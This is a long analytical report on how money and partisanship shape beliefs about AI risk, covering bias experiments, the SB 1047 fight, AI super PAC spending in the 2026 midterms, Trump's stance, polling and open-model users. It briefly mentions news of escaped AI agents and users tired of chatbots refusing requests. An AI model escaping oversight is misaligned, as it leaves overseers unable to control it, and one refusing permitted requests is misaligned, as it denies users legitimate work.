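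Marc Andreessen may have talked himself into a convenient belief, or he may have already held the belief and invested because of it. Money can also change how often other people hear an argument. If an investor pays to put one economist's case against regulation in front of a million readers, and nobody pays to promote an equally good reply, the public will hear mostly what suits investors. This can happen even if everyone involved is sincere and nobody changes their mind for money.

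### Talking oneself into a belief

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews the best-known evidence that interests can bias judgement. In the experiments, pairs of participants negotiated over a motorcyclist's $100,000 lawsuit against a driver. The researchers randomly assigned one member of each pair to be the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and gave both the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas. Before negotiating, each participant guessed how much a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, and earned a bonus for coming close. The judge had awarded $30,560. On average, the plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice as high as the defendants'.

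Nobody chose a side, so sorting can't explain this. Bluffing can't easily explain it either, since a dishonest guess risked losing the bonus. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a version in which some pairs learned their roles only after reading the testimony and making their guesses. It tested whether people find it easier to interpret evidence with a bias than to abandon a fair estimate they have already made. The results supported this idea, although a later replication found effects about half as large. An investor who bought AI shares before looking into the risks resembles a plaintiff who knew his role before reading the testimony.

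Students arguing over an imaginary settlement may be unusually easy to sway. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) studied 473 debaters with much more practice, from 58 countries, at four international competitions. Organisers randomly assign each debater a side. After hearing the motion, debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not look anything up. Just before the debate, the researchers asked them how likely certain factual claims were to be true, and rewarded accuracy. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one claim concerned the share of British survey respondents who thought the Schengen Area did the UK more harm than good.

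Debaters rated claims that helped their own side about 7 percentage points likelier to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side would win the same debate in other rooms, where their own skill made no difference. An hour of listening to the other side did not remove either gap, and most of the difference over facts remained the next day. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. Experienced debaters' beliefs about facts shifted about half as much as usual, but they were as overconfident about their side as everyone else.

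These effects were about a fifth the size of those in earlier laboratory studies. The importance of a seven-point shift would also depend on the starting estimate. Lowering an estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 8% to 1% could turn a supporter of regulation into an opponent, while raising it from 50% to 57% would matter little. The debaters' average estimate on both sides was near the middle of the scale, so the result is a poor guide to how far an interest would shift beliefs about events people consider unlikely.

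Debaters whose opinions matched their assigned side got higher scores, so persuading oneself may be useful to anyone who argues for a living. The comparison with debaters fits professional campaigners better than Andreessen, who chose his side. Josh Vlasto, one of the two strategists who run the AI industry's main election fund, was previously a spokesman for the cryptocurrency industry's election fund. If he now sincerely believes that strict AI laws would be a disaster, he may have persuaded himself after taking the job, as a debater might after being assigned a side.

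Money has a similar effect even when people don't have to argue. Schwardmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who earned a commission for recommending a particular investment became about 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. They also cite a study of squatters, some of whom received legal title to their land almost by chance. The new owners came to view markets more favorably. Of these cases, this one is closest to an investor's situation because the stake was large and real, but owning property may also have taught the squatters something true about what markets can do.

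### Investing in what one already believes

Andreessen made his first fortune in the 1990s from Netscape, a web browser company. He has had a financial interest in technology and a high opinion of it for about thirty years, and it is no longer possible to tell which came first.

Investors' optimism is certainly due partly to self-selection, since people rarely put their savings into something they expect to fail. But an AI investor needs to believe only that AI will be powerful and profitable, not that it will be safe. Jaan Tallinn, one of the biggest donors to AI safety work, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also took part. Two early readers of Andreessen's essay were professional investors who shared his hopes but thought he had dismissed the dangers. If investors as a group worry less about extinction than other people who expect AI to be powerful,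 something other than their choice of investments must explain the difference.

### Little Tech and California's SB 1047

In July 2024 Andreessen and Ben Horowitz published "The Little Tech Agenda", in which they called bad government policy the biggest threat to start-ups. They argued that large companies can afford lobbyists and lawyers, while "Little Tech" has nobody to speak for it. They promised to back politicians of either party who supported start-ups. Most of their firm's money depends on start-ups, so the agenda served its interests, but they had been making the same argument about incumbents for at least a year. Andreessen also sat on the board of Meta, so the "Little Tech" label did not fully fit him.

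The agenda got its first big test in California, with state senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047. The bill applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and face lawsuits if they failed to take reasonable care and the model caused a disaster, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against the bill and criticised it on the firm's podcasts, and Y Combinator gathered founders' signatures on a letter against it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it too. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

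Hardly any start-up could spend $100 million on training a model, so the bill would have affected Little Tech mostly indirectly, for instance if Meta had stopped releasing open models that smaller companies build on. Some opponents warned that founders could go to prison. Under the original text, developers risked that only if they lied to the state about their safety plans, and the legislature removed this provision before the final vote. Newsom's reason for vetoing the bill was almost the opposite of the investors' complaint. He objected that it covered only the largest models and might give people a false sense of security about smaller ones.

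The campaign shows how money can amplify a sincere argument. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote a widely read article saying that the bill would hurt universities and small developers. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up, World Labs. Nothing suggests that the investment changed her opinion, and many academics without such a backer agreed with her. But a firm with investments in hundreds of companies can usually find a respected person who already believes what it wants the public to hear.

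Supporters of the bill also had interests. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm was one of the bill's sponsors. He had also co-founded a company that tests AI systems for dangerous weaknesses, and critics pointed out that a law requiring audits might bring it customers. He gave up his shares and invited investors who opposed the bill to do the same. He continued to support the bill, which is some evidence that the shares hadn't been his reason, although changing his mind by then would have made him look foolish.

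### The super PACs and the 2026 midterms

In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and other backers launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates they help. Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had become known for punishing unfriendly candidates in both parties. The new super PAC has one affiliate for Democrats, another for Republicans, and, according to Citation Needed, a non-profit arm that doesn't have to disclose its donors.

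Very few people funded Leading the Future. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), the official filing for 2025, lists $50.1 million in contributions. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million through their firm, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna each gave the same amount. The AI search company Perplexity gave the remaining $100,000. By the end of March 2026, Andreessen and Horowitz had doubled their gifts, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which meant that four people had provided about $75 million of the main committee's $75.5 million. These filings are better evidence of how strongly a few rich people felt than of how many people shared the group's aims.

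The group's strategists asked for a single national set of rules in Leading the Future (2025), a press release about its first advertisements, so the group wasn't campaigning against all regulation. National rules would also have suited companies that wanted to stop states from writing stricter ones.

One of those advertisements attacked Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress in Manhattan. As a state legislator, he had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The advertisement said groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried were backing him. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* found this inaccurate, because Bores had only received donations from people associated with effective altruism, which Bankman-Fried had once funded. According to Fortune (2026), Leading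 the Future spent $8 million trying to defeat Bores, and super PACs that favour AI safety spent $19 million supporting him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had received little financial support from either side and said he would not take direction from them.

If the donors wanted to spread their beliefs about AI, their advertisements were poorly suited to it. The other opening advertisement praised a Texas Republican as a "Trump conservative" who would promote American technology investment, but it never mentioned AI, as Gold (2025) observed in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. By August 2026 researchers had collected more than 175 advertisements from AI-funded groups, and most didn't discuss AI, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Voters might have learned from those that a candidate was tough on crime or loyal to the president, but not why Andreessen thinks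 AI is safe.

The money seems to have been aimed at politicians. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates had announced raising more than $140 million. They went on to spend much less than that in the elections. A member of Congress who hears that figure may decide to leave AI regulation alone without seeing an advertisement. Sacha Haworth, who runs a group critical of the industry, described the message as "Be afraid" in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Fear of this kind changes what politicians say and how they vote, but not necessarily what they believe.

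In the midterm elections that November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, with two races still undecided, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First, the main group on the other side, backed 17 candidates, ten of whom won. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. An analysis The Intercept published a few days before the vote found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Most of Leading the Future's candidates in close races lost. Its network also put millions of dollars into Darline Graham's Senate campaign in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, and she lost.

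Winning candidates didn't always adopt their backers' opinions. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of the state AI laws the group's donors opposed. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, won a seat in the House with help from Public First. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The spending doesn't appear to have made the public more optimistic, but it may still block a law, since opponents in Congress need to stop a bill at only one stage.

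### Financial interests among the cautious

Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms by its own account, while NDTV Profit reported that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. The optimists therefore did not vastly outspend the other side in these races, but they had more to spend elsewhere. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the whole election cycle, mostly to Republicans.

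Much of the cautious side's money also came from an AI company. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit linked to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic later gave more, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts the group's total at $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anyone who dismisses Leading the Future because investors fund it has at least some reason to be suspicious of Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety but depends heavily on a company that sells AI.

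David Sacks and others accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. Rules can do this. If every AI developer had to spend $5 million a year on compliance, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend a quarter. But legislation can exempt small companies, as both SB 1047 and the RAISE Act did. A start-up might eventually grow large enough for the rules to apply, but by then it could afford to comply.

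Anthropic's part in drafting SB 1047 doesn't fit very well with the accusation that it wanted regulation to burden its rivals. In July 2024 the company asked Wiener to drop a proposed new regulator and to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. The legislature made several of the changes it wanted, and Dario Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It seems more likely that Anthropic wanted lighter rules for itself. Google, Meta and OpenAI, all bigger than Anthropic, opposed the bill, which makes it less likely that the bill was a scheme to protect incumbents.

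A subtler version of the charge is that warnings work as advertising, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. Anthropic may well benefit from this, and from a reputation as the responsible company. But fear of AI can also lead to stricter laws and drive away customers. The charge also becomes impossible to test if it holds that a company profits both when it warns people and when it reassures them, since any behavior would then fit.

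Non-profit organisations that work on AI safety have a simpler financial interest, because they depend on grants from donors who think AI is dangerous. A director who concluded that the danger was small would have to lay off her staff. She was probably worried about AI before she took the job, but she may also interpret new research in ways that protect the organisation's funding.

### When beliefs and interests disagree

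Many well-paid people at AI companies are worried about AI, which suggests that their opinions don't simply follow their pay. In September 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of the leading laboratories signed a letter urging Newsom to approve SB 1047, and some of them worked for companies that were lobbying against it. After Bores lost his primary, OpenAI employees objected so strongly to Brockman's political spending that he dropped a planned gift of another $25 million to Leading the Future. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the demand and let him keep the shares.

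These people show that a strong belief can survive a large financial interest against it, but pay might still influence a different belief. An engineer who thinks AI could kill everyone and helps to build it anyway needs some way to justify her job. She may come to believe that AI is coming regardless and that it is better for careful people like her to be in charge. This could be true, but it would also conveniently let her keep both her fears and her salary. Financial incentives may therefore explain what laboratory staff believe about their own usefulness better than they explain what staff believe about the danger.

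Some people with no obvious financial reason to be calm about the risk of an AI catastrophe are also calm about it, including the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the writer Alan Jacobs. Some of them may have a reputation to protect, since it is embarrassing to change one's mind after dismissing a danger for years, but the same is true of people who have warned of it for years.

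### What would show that a stake changed a belief

To show that a financial stake changes people's beliefs about AI, a poll would need to survey the same people before and after they acquired one, and compare them with similar people who didn't. Finding that AI investors worry less than other people, or that industry researchers worry less than academics, wouldn't be enough, because people could be choosing work that suits the opinions they already hold.

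Start-up accelerators offer one way to test whether a financial stake changes people's beliefs about AI. Applicants who only just get in and those who only just miss out probably hold similar views about AI when they apply. If, a year later, those admitted were clearly calmer about AI than those rejected, their beliefs must have changed after they joined. Part of the change might still come from new friends or from learning more about the technology, so it would help to know whether founders who received a larger share of their company changed more than those who received less.

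An experiment could separate these causes better. Researchers could randomly give some participants shares in AI companies, have everyone read the same material about the risks, and then pay them for accurate forecasts of events within a year or two, such as whether a serious accident would lead a company to withdraw a model. Giving some participants their shares before the reading and others afterwards would also test whether financial interests slant how people read, as they seemed to in the motorcycle case. But small gifts of shares might have little effect, so a null result wouldn't reveal much about people whose entire fortune depends on AI.

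If financial stakes influence beliefs about AI, losing a stake should also change those beliefs. Someone whose shares in an AI company had kept her calm should become somewhat more worried after selling them, even without new evidence. An employee who leaves a safety organisation for an unrelated job should become somewhat less worried. But former employees may have left because their opinions had already changed, so a researcher would have to ask about their opinions before they decided to leave.

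People who already have a stake may be less biased by it if they list the weaknesses in their own case. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) repeated the motorcycle experiment with 49 pairs of business students and asked about half of the pairs to make such a list before guessing the judge's award. Without the list, plaintiffs guessed about $21,800 more than defendants on average, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. With it, the gap was about $4,700, and 4% failed to settle. Warning people about the bias had not worked in earlier experiments, as they expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

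Andreessen's partners and Anthropic's policy staff could try the same exercise before estimating how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. If their estimates were closer together than those of similar people who hadn't made a list, some of the original disagreement probably came from people interpreting the evidence to favor a side they had already chosen. The exercise wouldn't show whether they chose that side because of money or loyalty.

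## AI optimism and the American right after 2024

In February 2024, Donald Trump told Fox Business that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there". On 6 November 2026, three days after the midterm elections, he said he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)", his preferred name for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*. In between, he formed an alliance with some of the country's best-known technology investors and won a second term.

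A political party can reinforce beliefs much as a group of friends can. A Republican who has never thought about neural networks may adopt the president's opinion of them, and a founder who voted for Trump because of taxes may start defending his AI policy. This could help explain why people hold the same set of opinions about software, China and regulation even though these have little logical connection.

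### How investors came to support Trump

For most of 2023, neither party had a settled position on AI. That September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most advanced models. In October, President Biden signed a less demanding executive order, which required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government how they had tested them for safety.

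Andreessen had backed Hillary Clinton in 2016. He later gave the podcaster Bari Weiss his side of private meetings with Biden's officials in spring 2024. As he remembered it, the officials discouraged him from funding AI start-ups because they expected two or three big companies to run the industry under close government control, and he and Ben Horowitz decided after the meetings to support Trump.

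In June 2024, David Sacks co-hosted a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco. In July, the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Andreessen and Horowitz announced their support for Trump on their podcast. AI was only one of their reasons. They also objected to Biden's treatment of cryptocurrency companies and to his plan to tax very rich people on investment gains they hadn't yet cashed in, which Andreessen called the final straw. An investor could have supported Trump for these other reasons without an opinion on whether AI is safe.

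Elon Musk had endorsed Trump three days earlier. That August he supported SB 1047, the California safety bill that Andreessen's firm was lobbying against, so two of Trump's most prominent supporters in technology disagreed about AI regulation. More than 100 venture capitalists, including Reid Hoffman and Vinod Khosla, pledged to vote for Kamala Harris instead. In October Horowitz, a friend of hers, said he would give money to support her campaign as well.

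### The fight over state laws

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The following month, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. By then David Sacks was the White House's AI czar.

In May, House Republicans passed a tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for the bill, then said she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no if she had. Seventeen Republican governors objected too. In the Senate, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years, but Blackburn soon abandoned the compromise. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted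 to keep it.

The margin overstates the opposition. Once the clause was certain to fail, its supporters had little to gain by voting to keep it, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

Three weeks later the administration published its AI Action Plan, with more than 90 proposals. Accelerationists would like many of them, such as faster permits for data centres, fewer federal rules and encouragement for open-weight models. But the plan also included research into how models reach their answers and government tests of whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, both of which AI safety researchers had wanted for years.

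Republican leaders tried again in December to override state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, and failed. Trump then used an executive order to tell the Justice Department to sue states over those laws and to threaten some of the states' broadband funding. A president can't repeal a state law by himself, so he still needed the courts or Congress. A year later, Congress had not agreed on whether federal rules should replace state ones, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

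### Guardrails and the White House accord

The alliance became harder to describe in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and other heads of AI companies asked for slower development. Until then, Trump could say he was letting the industry do what it wanted. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that he blamed the warnings on "a lot of negative forces" and said, "Whoever wins AI wins." Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* (2026) says he pushed back against some of the technology's most prominent leaders. He called the danger a hoax and wrote that the country needed only a "High IQ" president to manage it.

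Trump's main argument was competition with China. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that he sees AI as a contest between America and China and wants as little regulation as possible so that America stays ahead. Andreessen makes the same argument in one of his seven claims, but Trump can accept it without accepting the other six.

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The companies promised to have internal and external auditors assess the safety of their systems. The accord is voluntary, and although it left open later regulation, Trump described its purpose as self-policing. Both sides could claim a gain, since the companies had accepted that their work should be checked and Trump had kept Congress out of it.

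Five days later, Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. According to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026), its members include Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Kupor was previously managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz. Trump also ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Researchers normally use the term for systems more capable than people, which Bernie Sanders has proposed banning permanently. Trump uses it for all AI, including chatbots that Sanders would not ban, so the two disagree a little less than their slogans imply.

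Trump held to his position after the midterms. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he said AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that he also said his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, are preparing bills on independent safety assessments and companies' liability for harm, but Trump can veto them.

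### Conservatives against the technology companies, and optimists on the left

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, used his programme *War Room* to campaign against the moratorium on state AI laws. He regards the technology billionaires as oligarchs and their hopes of merging people with machines as an attack on humanity. In October 2025 he signed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed it.

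Hawley has opposed the companies for longer, citing harm to workers and children as well as the risk of catastrophe. He and Blumenthal now want a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI systems. His objections and Bannon's come from concerns about work, family, religion and the power of big companies that many conservatives share. Conservative values can therefore lead to either side of the AI debate, depending on which a person puts first. For example, an investor who puts free markets first will tend to agree with Andreessen, while a churchgoer who puts the uniqueness of human beings first may be appalled by Beff Jezos.

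When Trump called the danger from AI a hoax, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took it seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Kevin Cramer called the president's stance "the least popular position in America". Senator John Kennedy worried about "an independent species" that would no longer work for us. Tillis, the only senator who had voted to keep the moratorium, said, "It's not a hoax." He hadn't necessarily changed his mind, since he could fear AI and still want Washington to deal with it rather than the states.

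Some of these politicians also had elections to think about. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in the swing state of Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development". He may have meant it, but it was also a safe thing to say to voters who were nervous about AI.

Many people on the left are optimistic about AI. In *Abundance* (2025), the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson imagine a future in which AI has shortened the working week and everyone shares the profits. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported a moratorium on state AI laws. E/accs split about evenly between left and right in the informal Twitter poll that Asparouhova cited, although that was before the 2024 election. Hope for AI's benefits is common in both parties, but Trump's wing of the Republican Party has become associated with the narrower view that government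 should not interfere with the technology.

### How a party's position becomes a voter's opinion

Cue-taking means adopting the position of a trusted person or group without working through the issue oneself. It is often sensible, because few people have time to read an AI bill, and a party that has represented someone well on other subjects may do so again.

Geoffrey Cohen's welfare experiments, published as "Party over Policy" (2003), show how strongly party loyalty can affect people's views on policy. He gave liberal and conservative students a report about a proposed welfare scheme. One version was extremely generous, offering a family with one child about $800 a month, full medical insurance, job training and money for college. Another was extremely harsh, offering $250 a month and partial insurance, with a limit of 18 months. When the report didn't mention a party, liberals preferred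 the generous scheme and conservatives the harsh one. When it said that Democrats or Republicans in Congress supported the scheme, students followed their own party instead.

The students didn't notice this in themselves, but they thought other people, especially their political opponents, were likely to follow their party. In a further experiment, Cohen found that party support changed what students thought the scheme would do and which moral values they saw in it. So a Republican who hears that Trump opposes an AI safety rule may come to see the rule as helping China, without consciously deciding to agree with Trump. If Trump had supported the same rule, he might have seen it as protecting American families.

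House Speaker Mike Johnson similarly reinterpreted Trump's words, saying the president had only meant that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". Most people in the AI safety community would also accept that claim. This could be ordinary political tact, but a voter who heard only Johnson's version could agree with Trump without dismissing the danger.

Cohen's students were judging invented schemes and had little other information about them. In 2019 the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope published a similar experiment with a large sample of American adults. Some Republicans read that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one, and on average they moved toward the position attributed to him. But John Bullock's experiments (2011) gave people much more information about the policies, and it influenced them at least as much as the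 party labels did. Party cues should therefore matter most to people who know little about AI, and there may be fewer such people after months of news about escaped AI agents.

### Whether the parties could have taken opposite sides

Cohen's experiments don't explain why a party takes one side in the first place. In "Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization" (2019), the sociologist Michael Macy and colleagues tested whether chance could decide it. They recruited thousands of Democrats and Republicans online and randomly assigned them to ten separate groups. Participants said whether they agreed with each of 20 statements about issues on which the parties had no familiar positions. Those in two of the groups answered without seeing anyone else's opinions, while those in the other eight could see which party had been more inclined to agree so far.

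If Democratic and Republican values had settled these questions, the same party should have favoured a given statement in every world. By contrast, if each of the eight worlds had tipped at random, the same party would have ended up in favour in all of them for only about one statement in 128:

$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^8=\tfrac{1}{128}$$

Macy and colleagues found that the parties disagreed much more when participants could see what others thought, and that the parties often swapped sides from one experimental world to another. Democrats were more supportive of using AI to catch online criminals in one world, and Republicans were in another. The first few people to answer set the direction, and later participants followed their own party. This is path dependence, in which small early events determine a result that later looks inevitable.

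Some early events in American AI politics could easily have gone differently after 2023, though nobody can test what would have followed. Andreessen, for example, might have got on better with Biden's staff. Hawley was the first Republican senator to propose licences for AI, and Trump was frightened of AI until at least February 2024. If Trump had been president when ChatGPT came out, he might have signed the order on safety testing himself, and Democrats might have attacked it as a favour to big companies.

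Still, the parties started with different leanings, unlike in the experiment. Republicans have opposed many kinds of business regulation for decades, so they were probably more likely than not to end up against AI rules. The statements in the experiment were also deliberately obscure, and participants lost nothing by agreeing with them. A senator whose voters are worried about their jobs has more to lose by following the first person in his party to take a position.

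### What Republican and Democratic voters think

Ordinary voters are much less divided by party on AI than Trump and Sanders are. Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In late June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. The latest figures by party, from June 2025, are almost identical for Republicans and Democrats (Pew Research Center, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). In Pew's earlier surveys, Republicans were more worried than Democrats.

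Other questions produce a bigger gap. AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Navigator Research found that most people want more regulation of AI (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Democratic pollsters run Navigator, but the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) had a similar result among 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, who chose between more government regulation and letting companies regulate themselves. A fourth poll, by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, covered AI's effect on society and the risk of extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives its results by party.

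| Opinion | Survey date | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | Pew Research Center |
| AI is developing too fast | 24–28 September 2026 | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| Wants more regulation of AI | October 2026 | 74% | 61% | Navigator Research |
| Government should do more to regulate AI (Georgia) | 7–15 October 2026 | 82% | 61% | Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
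| AI is bad for society | October 2026 | 63% | 47% | The Pulse of NH |
| High risk of human extinction from AI | October 2026 | 40% | 24% | The Pulse of NH |

In a group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, someone who guessed that everyone who thinks AI is developing too fast is a Democrat, and that everyone else is a Republican, would be right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

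The parties differ more over what they want from AI policy. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that Republicans care more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats more about the environment. Large majorities of both parties want the government to keep AI under human control. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults thought Democrats would handle AI better, 21% chose Republicans, and 39% trusted neither.

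Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows signs of cue-taking. Between 2024 and February 2026, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61%, while among Democrats it rose from 54% to 74%. Each party trusted the government more when its own president was in office, so these changes may reflect views of Trump and Biden more than views of AI.

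Pew's question about companies is more revealing because the companies, unlike the government, hadn't changed hands. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026 the figures were 53% and 65%, and the companies' leaders had become much friendlier with Trump. If voters had been responding only to how the companies behaved, both parties would more likely have moved in the same direction. But Republicans and Democrats may have noticed different behavior, since a Democrat might care more about a chatbot's electricity use and a Republican more about whether it seems politically biased.

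A large international survey found that people on the left and right had similar preferences about AI regulation. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) showed more than 14,000 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, pairs of imaginary regulations. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that favoured safety, and those who thought AI was risky favoured safety more strongly. The left-right comparison combines all seven countries, so it could hide a difference within the United States, and the survey came before the arguments of September 2026. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that well-educated people with high incomes and professional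 jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. If the same is true in the United States, politicians and investors who judge public opinion by the people they meet most often would underestimate how strongly voters favour safety.

### A coalition that depends on Trump

Most Republican voters want more regulation, and their representatives disowned the president's view within days, which suggests that AI optimism isn't a conviction of the American right. The alliance looks more like a coalition whose members want the same policy for different reasons. Investors want start-ups to grow without new rules. Others want to beat China, and Trump also considers AI important to the stock market. They disagree when those aims conflict. The November rule that required data centre operators in five countries to get a licence before exporting advanced American chips pleased the China hawks, but it restricted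 the market for American technology.

The coalition also relies heavily on a few people. Republicans who think Trump is wrong about AI have little chance of passing a law over his veto, and those with no strong view have a good reason to repeat his. His motives are harder to judge. He reversed his position on AI in 2024 as the investors began to support him, which makes the position look negotiable. But he has since kept to it even when only 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI and the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for something else. A politician who only wanted to please voters or the industry would probably have changed course.

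Andreessen published both of his essays on AI the year before he endorsed Trump, so party politics is a poor explanation of his beliefs. It better explains the views of people who had no opinion about AI in 2023 and now share Trump's. Their views should be the quickest to change if Trump changes his, or when he leaves office. A pollster could partly test this sooner by truthfully telling a random half of Republican respondents that Trump signed an accord under which outside auditors assess the safety of AI systems, and then asking all the respondents whether such audits should be compulsory.

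## Open-source developers and beliefs about the risk of releasing models

Open-source developers were giving away their work long before either American party had a policy on AI. Many now release open-weight models too, and they tend to think this is safe. They have some good reasons, since they use the models every day and little of the harm predicted in the best-known early warning about releasing one happened. But they also belong to communities where people earn thanks and a reputation by releasing their work.

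### What users of open models think about misuse

r/LocalLLaMA is a large Reddit forum for people who run AI models on their own computers. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments written there between March 2023 and January 2025. They used software to sort the posts by topic, then closely read more than 120 of the busiest threads.

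In those threads, members saw little risk in misuse. They argued that there will be bad actors whatever models are available, so regulators are trying to solve an unsolvable problem. Some suspected that "safety" was an excuse for large companies to shut out competitors. Others predicted that if trusted websites stopped hosting models, people would get them from less secure places. Some thought companies released models partly to defeat regulation in advance, because "enforcement becomes pointless" once copies are everywhere.

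The argument that there will always be bad actors doesn't show that releasing a model adds little risk. There will always be burglars too, but locks still prevent burglaries because many burglars can't pick them. The risk depends on how many people would use an open model to do harm they couldn't or wouldn't have done otherwise.

One researcher did all the coding for the study, and the study doesn't measure what share of members held each view. People who were worried about the risks may have kept quiet or never joined. The posts end in January 2025, so the study doesn't cover members' views of the much more capable models released since.

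People were often drawn to open models for practical reasons unrelated to danger. One member needed to keep therapy patients' information private. Another calculated that processing 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $20 in electricity at home, compared with $400 through the cheapest online service. Others were tired of chatbots that refused requests, and one compared limiting a model for safety to making "a dull knife that can't cut". These people would lose some of these benefits if a law restricted open models, which gives them a motive to think the models are safe.

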